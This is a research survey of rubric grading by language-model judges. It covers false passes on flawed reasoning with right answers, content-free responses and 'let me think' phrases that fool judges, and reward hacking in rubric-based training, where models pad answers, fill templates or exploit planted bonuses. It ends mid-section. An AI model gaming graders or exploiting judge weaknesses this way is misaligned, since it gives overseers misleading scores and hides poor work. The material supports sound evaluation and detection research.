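Experts often disagree about how much reasoning an answer needs. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 45 case solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. They also cite a study in which Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 beginner law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The average gap between the highest and lowest grades was 6.47 points. Using more graders widens this gap, but only 42% of the grades were within a point of the exam's average.

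Detailed criteria reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *PRBench*, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria, but when two experts judged which criteria a response met, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.589. The *MoReBench* experts agreed more on the same kind of task, with a kappa of 0.75. Experts can accept that an answer must "apply the law to the facts" and still disagree about whether a particular sentence does so.

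Nagl and colleagues recommend treating expert grades as a range of plausible judgments, with no single true grade. This describes the disagreement accurately, but a pass mark or a training reward still needs one number. Averaging the grades provides one, but it may not match anyone's view. Suppose half of a panel accepts "the shops may have been stronger all along" as a sufficient alternative explanation, and the other half wants a specific cause, such as location. The average would be half marks, which neither group thinks is right. It would be better to decide before grading how specific the explanation must be, based on what the shop chain needs to make its decision.

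Another solution is to state the standard openly. For a separate set of 150 cases, *MoReBench* names a moral theory and grades the reasoning by that theory alone. Under act utilitarianism, the reasoning has to include an estimate of the effects on everyone's well-being, while under Kantian ethics it has to cover whether everyone could act on the same principle. Graders can then see more easily what is missing, but someone still has to choose the theory.

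*MoReBench* told the experts writing criteria for its main set to avoid relying on any theory and to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. Reviewers had to remove criteria that assumed moral claims many philosophers reject. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) takes a similar approach to law. Two of its criteria call for arguments from every party's perspective and replies to compelling counterarguments, and neither specifies who should win.

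A criterion can require a response to deal with a consideration while leaving the verdict open. In the climbing example, the wording might vary like this:

| Criterion | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Mentions that Alex shows signs of altitude sickness | Any answer that repeats the question |
| Concludes that Alex's condition outweighs the research | Only answers with one verdict |
| Says how Alex's condition affects the risk of going on, and uses this in the recommendation | Reasoned answers with either verdict |

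"Turn back, because nobody could rescue Alex if the confusion got worse" meets the last criterion, and so does "Go on for now, because the signs are mild and may pass, but turn back if Alex is no better at the next stop." The answer that only restated the dilemma does not. A rubric could also require each response to address the strongest reason against its own recommendation, which is the lost research if it recommends turning back, or the danger to Alex if it recommends going on.

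Criteria that look neutral can still favour some views. The climbing rubric gives two points for conceding that pushing on may be more respectful of Maya's wishes, so someone who thinks her wishes should not count here loses points for a defensible opinion. It also penalises any claim that one option is universally correct, including a climber's view that a team should always turn back when a member is confused. Some verdicts may deserve a penalty whatever the argument for them, and *MoReBench* lets its experts set such penalties. In this rubric, recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya has a weight of −3.

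## Can graders tell a real step from one that is merely present?

Model judges catch most reasoning that is obviously empty, but they often overlook a missing step when the final answer is right. Even a rubric that clearly states the minimum content a step needs can therefore lead to a *false pass*, in which a grader credits a step or criterion that does not deserve it. Researchers measure false passes by planting flaws in solutions and counting how many the graders miss.

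### Flaws behind right answers

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws into each, keeping the final answer correct. The resulting Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset has 1,001 flawed solutions. The table illustrates the flaws with a class of 24 students, in which half are reading, a third are playing board games and the other 4 are doing homework.

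| Flaw | What the researchers did | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Deleted a fact from the question | The question no longer gives the class size, but the solution still starts from 24 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | The solution subtracts 20 from 24 before it works out the 20 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | The solution jumps from "12 are reading" to "4 are doing homework" |
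| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the answer in grand language | "4 is the only number that preserves the structure of the class" |

Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Any lower grade for a flawed solution counted as correct. This standard is lenient because a grader could deduct a point for the wrong reason and still get credit.

The models also graded two control sets, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. The controls make it possible to tell whether a grader is checking the reasoning or only the answer:

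| Grader | Sound, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Flawed, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The nine models | At least 90.5% | At least 97.4% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

The first three rows describe ideal graders, and the last row gives the actual results. On flawed solutions with right answers, OpenAI's o1 was correct 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so difficulty with the mathematics can't explain the low scores.

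A language model wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have rejected them by recognising its style. To test this, the team produced 240 more that imitated the style of the correct solutions. Five of the grading models still rejected between 89% and nearly 100% of these.

### Empty text and missing steps

The type of flaw made a large difference. Sun and colleagues give exact detection rates for three open models:

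| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

The leading models showed a similar pattern, and all did poorly on missing reasoning. Three process reward models and a fourth model built for grading also did poorly on it, catching only 18% to 49% of the solutions with a missing step, compared with 74% to 91% of the circular ones.

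The high rates for circular reasoning probably overstate how well graders would detect response B, the page of platitudes about the shop chain. The instructions for writing the circular solutions asked for extreme confidence and fancy words, and an "Axiom of Distributional Necessity" is easier to notice than B's ordinary business prose. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models noticed a sentence that researchers had inserted into their private reasoning. The models were much worse at detecting a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from anything than one about the Amazon rainforest.

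The grading instructions may explain some of the failures. They define a 3 as "All parts of the question are answered accurately and completely", which sounds like a standard for answers. None of their six graded examples loses marks for a missing step or a circular argument. But they also tell the grader to judge strictly by the reasoning. The open models were given a shorter version that required a verdict of "Incorrect" for any logical gap, even if the answer was right, and they still had the same problem.

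### When the grader fills the gap

Some graders supplied the missing reasoning themselves. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the matchbox-car solution, which derives 20 trucks from a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". It dismissed the invented principle as unnecessary, then credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, so 3t = 60 and t = 20. The solution contains none of these equations, and its one useful sentence only confirms that 20 fits.

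In another problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25, without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have subtracted 15 "internally".

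Graders do this with harder mathematics too. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student's proof that defines a graph wrongly and then applies to it a valid theorem about matching people with objects. One grading gave the proof 0 points because the theorem was meaningless for that graph. Another gave it 6 on the grounds that the student had implicitly corrected the definition, but the proof does not support this. Graders in the study also added up points criterion by criterion without considering that the early error had invalidated the later steps.

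*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found a similar fault in a grader based on OpenAI's o3, which sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. But the grader wasn't lenient overall. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute many of the false passes to *answer confirmation bias*. The grader can easily work out the right answer, and finding it in the solution makes the reasoning seem sound. They offer three kinds of evidence for this explanation.

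First, they had a language model classify each grader's chain of thought, or a summary of it where the developer hides the original. Graders often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. But solving first can't be the whole explanation. People labelled 100 of these records and found that the grader had solved the problem first in 38 and gone through the solution step by step in 62. GPT-6 Astra went through the matchbox-car solution step by step and still passed it. The language model's classifications are rough, since they matched the human labels only about three quarters of the time.

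The second kind of evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict something about the text it is reading. The researchers trained a probe on solutions that GPT-oss-20B had graded correctly. It told sound reasoning from flawed 89% of the time, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly passed. As the model reasoned about those solutions, the probe's estimated probability that they were sound rose from about 50% to over 80%.

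This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's verdict was correct in all of the probe's training examples. The probe may have learned only to predict the verdict, and it would then fail on every solution where the verdict was wrong. A second probe avoids this problem because it was also trained on wrongly passed solutions, but it too did little better than chance on them.

The results by type of flaw suggest the opposite, however. On shuffled solutions, a probe was 84% accurate, but the same model's verdicts were only 22.8% accurate. Even if the probe was right about every flaw the model caught, the probe must also have been right about nearly 80% of the flaws the model missed. The model may have detected the disorder without treating it as a reason to deduct points. GPT-5.4 did this explicitly when it called the order of one scrambled solution "not ideal" but found no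 real logical flaw.

The third and strongest evidence comes from *patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded from another text. The method has three steps:

1. Take a flawed solution that the grader passed, and make a copy in which the answer is one higher, such as 21 instead of 20.
2. Run the grader on the copy and record its internal activity at the answer.
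3. Run the grader on the original, but substitute the recorded activity when it reaches the answer.

The grader's input still contains the same reasoning and the same right answer, but the grader processes the answer as if it were wrong. In four open models, this changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect". Changing the answer in the text itself had about the same effect.

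Patching changes only the answer, so it shows that the answer influences the verdict. It doesn't show that a grader would find the flaw if it couldn't see the answer. A solution with a wrong answer should fail, and a grader can reject it without examining the reasoning. In one example, patching made the grader reject an empty solution only because of a coefficient of 22 that should have been 21. In another, the grader accepted both the empty reasoning and the altered answer.

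Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers, but they did not test this. Process reward models may learn it from labels that other models generate. A strong model can often repair a bad step and still reach the right answer, which makes the step look good.

### How well do people do?

The same team tested 195 American adults with at least a high-school education. Each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, a gap of 6.3 points. For Claude Fable 5, the gap was at least 11 points. People also spent less time grading than solving, but the models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems.

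People had a smaller gap but scored lower than Fable 5, at 74.5% compared with 83.4%, even though Fable 5's test included harder problems. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions and were close to chance on missing steps.

Teachers and mathematicians would presumably do better than the general public. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model judges with human graders on real students' work. Every model judge made severe errors in at least 26% of cases. The model judges tended to reward roughly correct work, while the human graders were stricter about rigour.

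A competent reader may not consider an omitted step a flaw, which could explain the poor results on missing steps. Most adults can subtract 15 from 40, and mathematicians leave out much harder steps when they write for one another. Perhaps the people and the models detected many of the gaps but didn't count them as flaws.

That would be reasonable for someone who only wants to know how far Henry rode, since they can fill in the subtraction and move on. But the gap matters if the grade is supposed to measure reasoning, because a student who copied the answer could have written the same solution as one who subtracted 15. The low scores for missing steps therefore probably reflect both flaws that graders overlooked and disagreement about what a solution has to include. In a better test, competent readers would first decide which omissions they consider unacceptable. The scores for missing premises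 are less open to this objection, since no reader can recover a number that the question doesn't give.

### Procedural phrases

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, studied missing and faulty steps separately. They used 450 solutions from the OpenAI dataset of labelled steps, choosing only those in which every step was correct and made progress. In one set of copies, they replaced one middle step with a version that contradicted the earlier steps. In another, they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. The judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025.

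When the judges were given only the faulty step and the steps before it, they caught 83% to 95% of the faults. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but it also rejected 30% of the unaltered steps. When the judges were given a complete solution, they identified the exact faulty step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none.

The judges were also too generous about missing steps. When 70% of the middle steps were removed, they rated the solutions' completeness at 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 on average, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. Those reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps, rather than from people.

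The faulty steps that o4-mini accepted contained disproportionately many procedural words and phrases, such as "let", "cancel", "substitute" and "just need". Those it rejected were more likely to contain fractions, roots and other symbols that it could check against earlier lines. This is only a correlation in one model, but it suggests a weakness that template-filling could exploit, because a step can include a phrase like "substitute the values" without showing the substitution.

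Phrases that merely sound thoughtful can also influence a judge. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, asked 17 models to choose the better of two answers. Inserting a phrase like "let me think" between the answers typically reduced accuracy by 2% to 9% on factual questions, and by 10% to 15% in the worst cases on matters of preference. But the wrong answer always came second, so the phrase may have worked partly by drawing attention to whatever followed it.

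A second experiment avoided this problem by randomising the order of the answers and adding an argument for the wrong one at the end. A one-sentence claim that most experts preferred the wrong answer misled the models more than a long fake argument did. GPT-5 was among the most robust models in the study.

### Responses with no content at all

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave model judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. On average across five sets of questions, o1 accepted 6% of these responses, Claude 4 Sonnet 12%, GPT-4o 15%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B 67% and Meta's Llama 3 70B 81%.

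To fix this, the researchers labelled 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Two judges trained on this mixture accepted only 0.1% and 0.8% of the content-free responses and still agreed well with human graders on ordinary ones.

These judges are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models. Newer models did better in the study by Sun and colleagues, so they would probably do better on this test too.

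A newer experiment suggests that some of the weakness remains. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, marked copies of a project that each had one planted fault. One copy had a test script that read the data but tested nothing, the software equivalent of B's "I have reviewed every step above". Another claimed a causal effect when the model had estimated only an association. The original project averaged 95%, and only one fault, replacing the real data with random numbers, lowered the mark substantially. The graders may have noticed some of the other faults and considered them minor, since each affected only part of a large project. Even so, a user who saw only the mark would not have known about the empty test.

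Judges can also mistake activity for progress when they grade AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated long sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished its task, even if none of the actions had changed anything. Even with an explicit warning about sequences that only read data, GPT-4o scored 0.537 at detecting false successes, where guessing would score 0.5.

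### Hiding the answer and quoting the support

The patching experiment makes hiding the final answer an obvious remedy, but Sun and colleagues did not test it. It might not help much, because a strong grader can solve the problem itself and the last calculation often reveals the answer anyway. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises a further doubt, that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct may not be able to judge the reasoning either.

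Some evidence supports hiding the question from the grader instead. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of content-free responses fell from 88% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. This method works only for comparing a response with a known answer. Someone grading the reasoning needs the question to tell whether the solution invented one of its premises.

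A rubric can also require the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) proposes a program to confirm that the passage exists. In Henry's case, if a criterion required the subtraction, the judge would have nothing to quote from DeepSeek-R1. But a passage that exists may still not deserve credit, since a legal answer may state a rule only to reject it. An omission has no passage to quote, so under the proposal the judge gives a reason instead.

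*QUBRIC* (2026) takes a related approach by telling its judge not to give credit where the judge would have to fill gaps. This instruction addresses the mistake in the matchbox-car case, but its effect in isolation is unknown. Both remedies are sensible, but neither has yet been shown to reduce false passes for empty steps.

### Checking the steps in order

Telling a grader to follow the solution step by step is not enough, since Sun and colleagues' instructions already did so. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a stricter prompt that tells the grader to inspect the given steps and not to solve the problem again, but the paper does not measure the effect of that instruction separately.

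Checking each step for errors also misses some unsound solutions and rejects many good ones. Ren and colleagues tested a step checker on solutions with correct answers, some of which the models had reached through shortcuts. It passed 15% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53% of the others, often for small mistakes that did not affect the argument.

Reference solutions seem more useful. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that grading olympiad proofs in several stages, with a set of reference solutions for comparison, worked substantially better than grading them in one pass. But when Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and attempts to elicit harmful content in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a single rubric gave the best results, and splitting the criteria into smaller parts consistently did worse. The study did not test whether separate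 criteria help to catch empty steps, but it is a good reason to test a split rubric before relying on it.

Warning graders about superficial reasoning has mixed results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the warnings raised accuracy by up to 10% on chemistry questions. On a set of preference questions, they rarely helped, and asking reasoning models to reflect on their judgment reduced accuracy by as much as 8%.

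### Using several judges

A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

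Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, so if all nine accept an empty step, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Asking one judge repeatedly can be even worse. In the olympiad study, repeated gradings of the flawed matching proof clustered so tightly that a majority vote could not correct them.

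Mittal and Arike are more optimistic, because their three judges often missed different faults. They suggest that combining the judges could raise the detection rate above 98%. But if one objection were enough to reject a step, the combined judges would also reject at least 30% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone rejects that many. The figure would be about 44% if the judges' false alarms were independent.

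### Testing the grader with planted responses

Planted responses measure how often a grader gives a false pass, though they don't directly improve it. They can also become training examples, as in the repair for content-free responses. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) includes 100 empty answers when it checks its answer grader, with the same prompt and settings as in the real grading. The legal proposal would require every judge and rubric to pass a test with known outcomes before grading real answers.

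A test with planted flaws needs strict scoring, because a judge can reject a flawed response for an irrelevant reason. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in research designs, counts a flaw as found only if the judge identifies what the researchers changed, how they changed it and why the change is harmful, so a complaint that a response "lacks depth" would not count.

The opposite mistake is to treat every unexpected objection as a false alarm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 cases in which judges had flagged a response that avoided the planted error. In 22 cases, the response contained a different, real error. Two of the other cases were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

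Changing the rubric can reveal whether a judge is applying it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 17% of cases for one set of responses and 32% for another.

The shop chain could build a similar test from its three responses. The grader should pass A's check, reject B's and find the arithmetic error in C's. It should also reject A's check after someone deletes the subtraction, and its verdict on B's check should stay the same if B's conclusion changes from "no" to "yes". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each criterion, so that readers can spot a criterion that accepts anything even when the average is good.

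The test also has to be large enough. If a grader passes none of 30 independent empty responses, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 10% (by a standard rule, 3 ÷ 30). With 300 responses, the limit falls to about 1%, but only for the kinds of empty response in the test.

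## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric score?

Training a model on a rubric score usually improves its reasoning at first. With enough training, the model may also learn what the grader credits by mistake and what the rubric fails to penalise. Its score can then keep rising while its responses get worse, which researchers call *reward hacking*. False passes do more harm during training than in a one-off test, because each one makes the model more likely to repeat the fault.

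### Gains in mathematics

Yuan, Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model using their Rubric Reward Model, which scores mathematical solutions out of ten. They compared it with the same model trained only on right answers, with all other settings unchanged. The main test was AIME 2024, an American high-school contest with 30 problems. Each model attempted each problem 1,024 times, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both a right answer and a sound solution. Training on the rubric score raised the share of problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6% (from about 8 problems to about 19). When only the answer had to be right, the share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%.

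The kinds of error behind right answers also changed. Miracle Steps, where the model jumps to a correct expression without deriving it, fell from 175 to 50. Cases where the model used an operation without checking that it was allowed fell from 232 to 113. But side errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The responses had grown longer, and the researchers think the extra derivations and checks gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

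The model that verified the solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the Rubric Reward Model, so it might have been biased towards the rubric-trained model's solutions. A human check found little sign of this. Gemini wrongly rejected 17% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16% of the other model's. It wrongly passed 1 of 153 unsound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other, so its false passes, if anything, helped the other model.

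The human labels also suggest a smaller improvement than the headline figure. Among the right answers that people checked, 33% of the rubric-trained model's had unsound reasoning, compared with 38% of the other model's. That sample was meant to test Gemini, so it may not be a fair comparison of the two models. Still, the human labels are compatible with the headline figure, because a model with 1,024 attempts needs only one sound solution. If its chance per attempt rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, its chance of finding at least one rises from about 19% to 64%.

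Xie and colleagues attach each rubric item to a numbered step. They compared this method with *Rubrics as Rewards*, which gives the whole response a single score. With step scores, 14 of 30 responses (46.7%) on the 2025 contest had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) with a single score. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues also measured looping, where a model keeps repeating or rechecking steps without making progress. Across 960 responses per model, the single-score model looped in 48.1% and the step-score model in 26.5%. They blame the single score for rewarding visible effort. However, the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses, so the rubric can't have created the looping. The rubric may have changed the form looping takes, since the untrained model used about one self-correcting phrase per response and the single-score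 model used about 25.

### When the grader is weak

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the grader's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

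Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and checked how many of them the whole panel rejected:

> exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

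A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove by itself that the model is exploiting the grader more, because the rate also rises when the model makes fewer real improvements. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early in training and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate goes from 39% to 65% even though the number of wrong credits is the same. But other measurements also suggest exploitation. The weak grader's score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader did best at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in the exploitation rate.

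Checking the weak grader before training would have made it look better than it turned out to be. On the untrained model's responses, it wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria in medicine and 20% in science. Training then rewarded the model for producing more of the responses that caused these mistakes.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and used language models to sort them into three kinds. The examples here illustrate each kind with the shop chain's question.

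| What the grader does | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a comparison of the two quarters and a correct result. Response C makes the comparison, gets 2 instead of 1, and earns the credit. |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a specific alternative explanation. Response B mentions "other factors", and the grader assumes this means location. |
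| Checks too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the size of the earlier lead. A response says that earlier sales are important context. |

The grading instructions said to credit a compound criterion only if the response met every part of it, but overlooking a part was still the most common error. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore makes fewer of these mistakes, but they seem to be of the same kinds.

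The strong grader's exploitation rate is harder to interpret, because the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected a credit the grader had given. In a separate test, the grader agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did (around 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect).

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten responses to each question, and calculate how probable those responses would have been if it hadn't seen the rubric:

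> gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. When the model was trained with the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The weak grader's own score did not indicate that training should stop.

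### When the rubric leaves something out

Better grading didn't remove the second problem. The researchers had the three panel models compare responses from the original medical model with responses from the version trained with the strong grader. The panel chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original model's response on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

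On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses were almost three times as long as before. Overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weak grader as with the strong one.

However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubric encouraged, and other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

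Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. A language model classified 12,956 of their criteria, and presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, including those that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

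Such a rubric favours adding text. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a one-point presence criterion and a 20% chance of containing an error. If the rubric deducts one point for only one in ten of these errors, the sentence gains 0.20 points on average and loses 0.02, so a model trained to raise its score should keep adding sentences like it. If a grader accepts "other factors may have influenced the outcome" for a criterion about alternative explanations, the added text doesn't need any content, and filling in a template is the easiest way to earn the points.

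The model also has to guess what is in the rubric. When the researchers showed the untrained model the rubric, the panel scored its responses 0.75 out of 1 in medicine and 0.65 in science. The versions trained with the weak grader never scored that high without seeing the rubric. So the model could already write what the criteria required, and much of its shortfall without the rubric came from not knowing which points they would cover. A model can compensate by mentioning everything the rubric might include.

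The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, and false claims became more common as training went on. But nobody changed the balance of the criteria and retrained the model to see whether the problem went away, and there was only one run for each combination of field and grader. The longer medical responses also contained more factual claims, some of them false, so they were not empty in the way that response B is.

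This fault is hard to detect with another rubric. The medical model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The gap measure also kept improving, because it compares the model's answers with those it would write for the rubric, even if the rubric is faulty.

### Changing the criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found clearer cases of template-filling. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate test questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the eight-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training grader rose to 72%. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists with little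 content. In science, every late response reached the length limit.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step. A response that uses a standard set of headings to satisfy "well organised" then earns those points only some of the time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

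| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The table also suggests that stopping training before the decline helps more than dropout does. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average of either dropout version. Finding that peak requires a stronger judge, but only for occasional tests, which cost much less than using it to grade every training response.

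The mathematics in the paper helps explain why dropout only slows the problem. If a response beats its group's average by *u* points on the full rubric, and each criterion drops out with probability *f*, the expected lead is (1 − f)u. The factor (1 − f) is the same for every response, and the training method then rescales the scores, so dropout makes the reward for a shortcut less steady but leaves it as large on average as before.

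Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one on a single 4-point criterion and the other on four 1-point criteria. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both still lead by 2 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for a trick that depends on one heavily weighted criterion than for a response that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

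Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further in both fields. With 60% of the criteria dropped, though, the medical model did slightly worse than with no dropout. So did a model trained with more weight on the criteria that separated good responses from bad ones at that point in training, perhaps because it was learning to exploit those criteria. It averaged 27.0 late in training.

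### Planting a weakness and watching for it

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models find a grader's weaknesses by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

> training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also record the score without the bonus, so they can estimate when the model starts to exploit the bonus.

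A small Qwen3 model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature was common in good responses early in training. Self-praise, which had been more common in poor responses, took the longest to appear. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

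This pattern is a bad sign for rubrics that reward the parts of an argument. Good arguments usually have evidence and a check, so a model would probably learn early that the labels earn points. The format runs are less discouraging. The model never exploited the format bonus on the medical task, and the format spread slowly on the other task, apparently because a small model had trouble producing it. Larger models would have less trouble.

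The same team built an AI agent, RHDA, to detect exploitation from the training log. It can read the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics, but it isn't told which feature earns the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. The better of two versions detected the exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 16 steps in five of them. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three runs. Tidy headings and a reassuring check look harmless in a single response, so a monitor may need to see that every response has acquired them to detect the exploitation.

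The comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. RHDA also doesn't repair anything, so someone still has to rewrite the criterion or stop the training.

### Giving the grader less to work with

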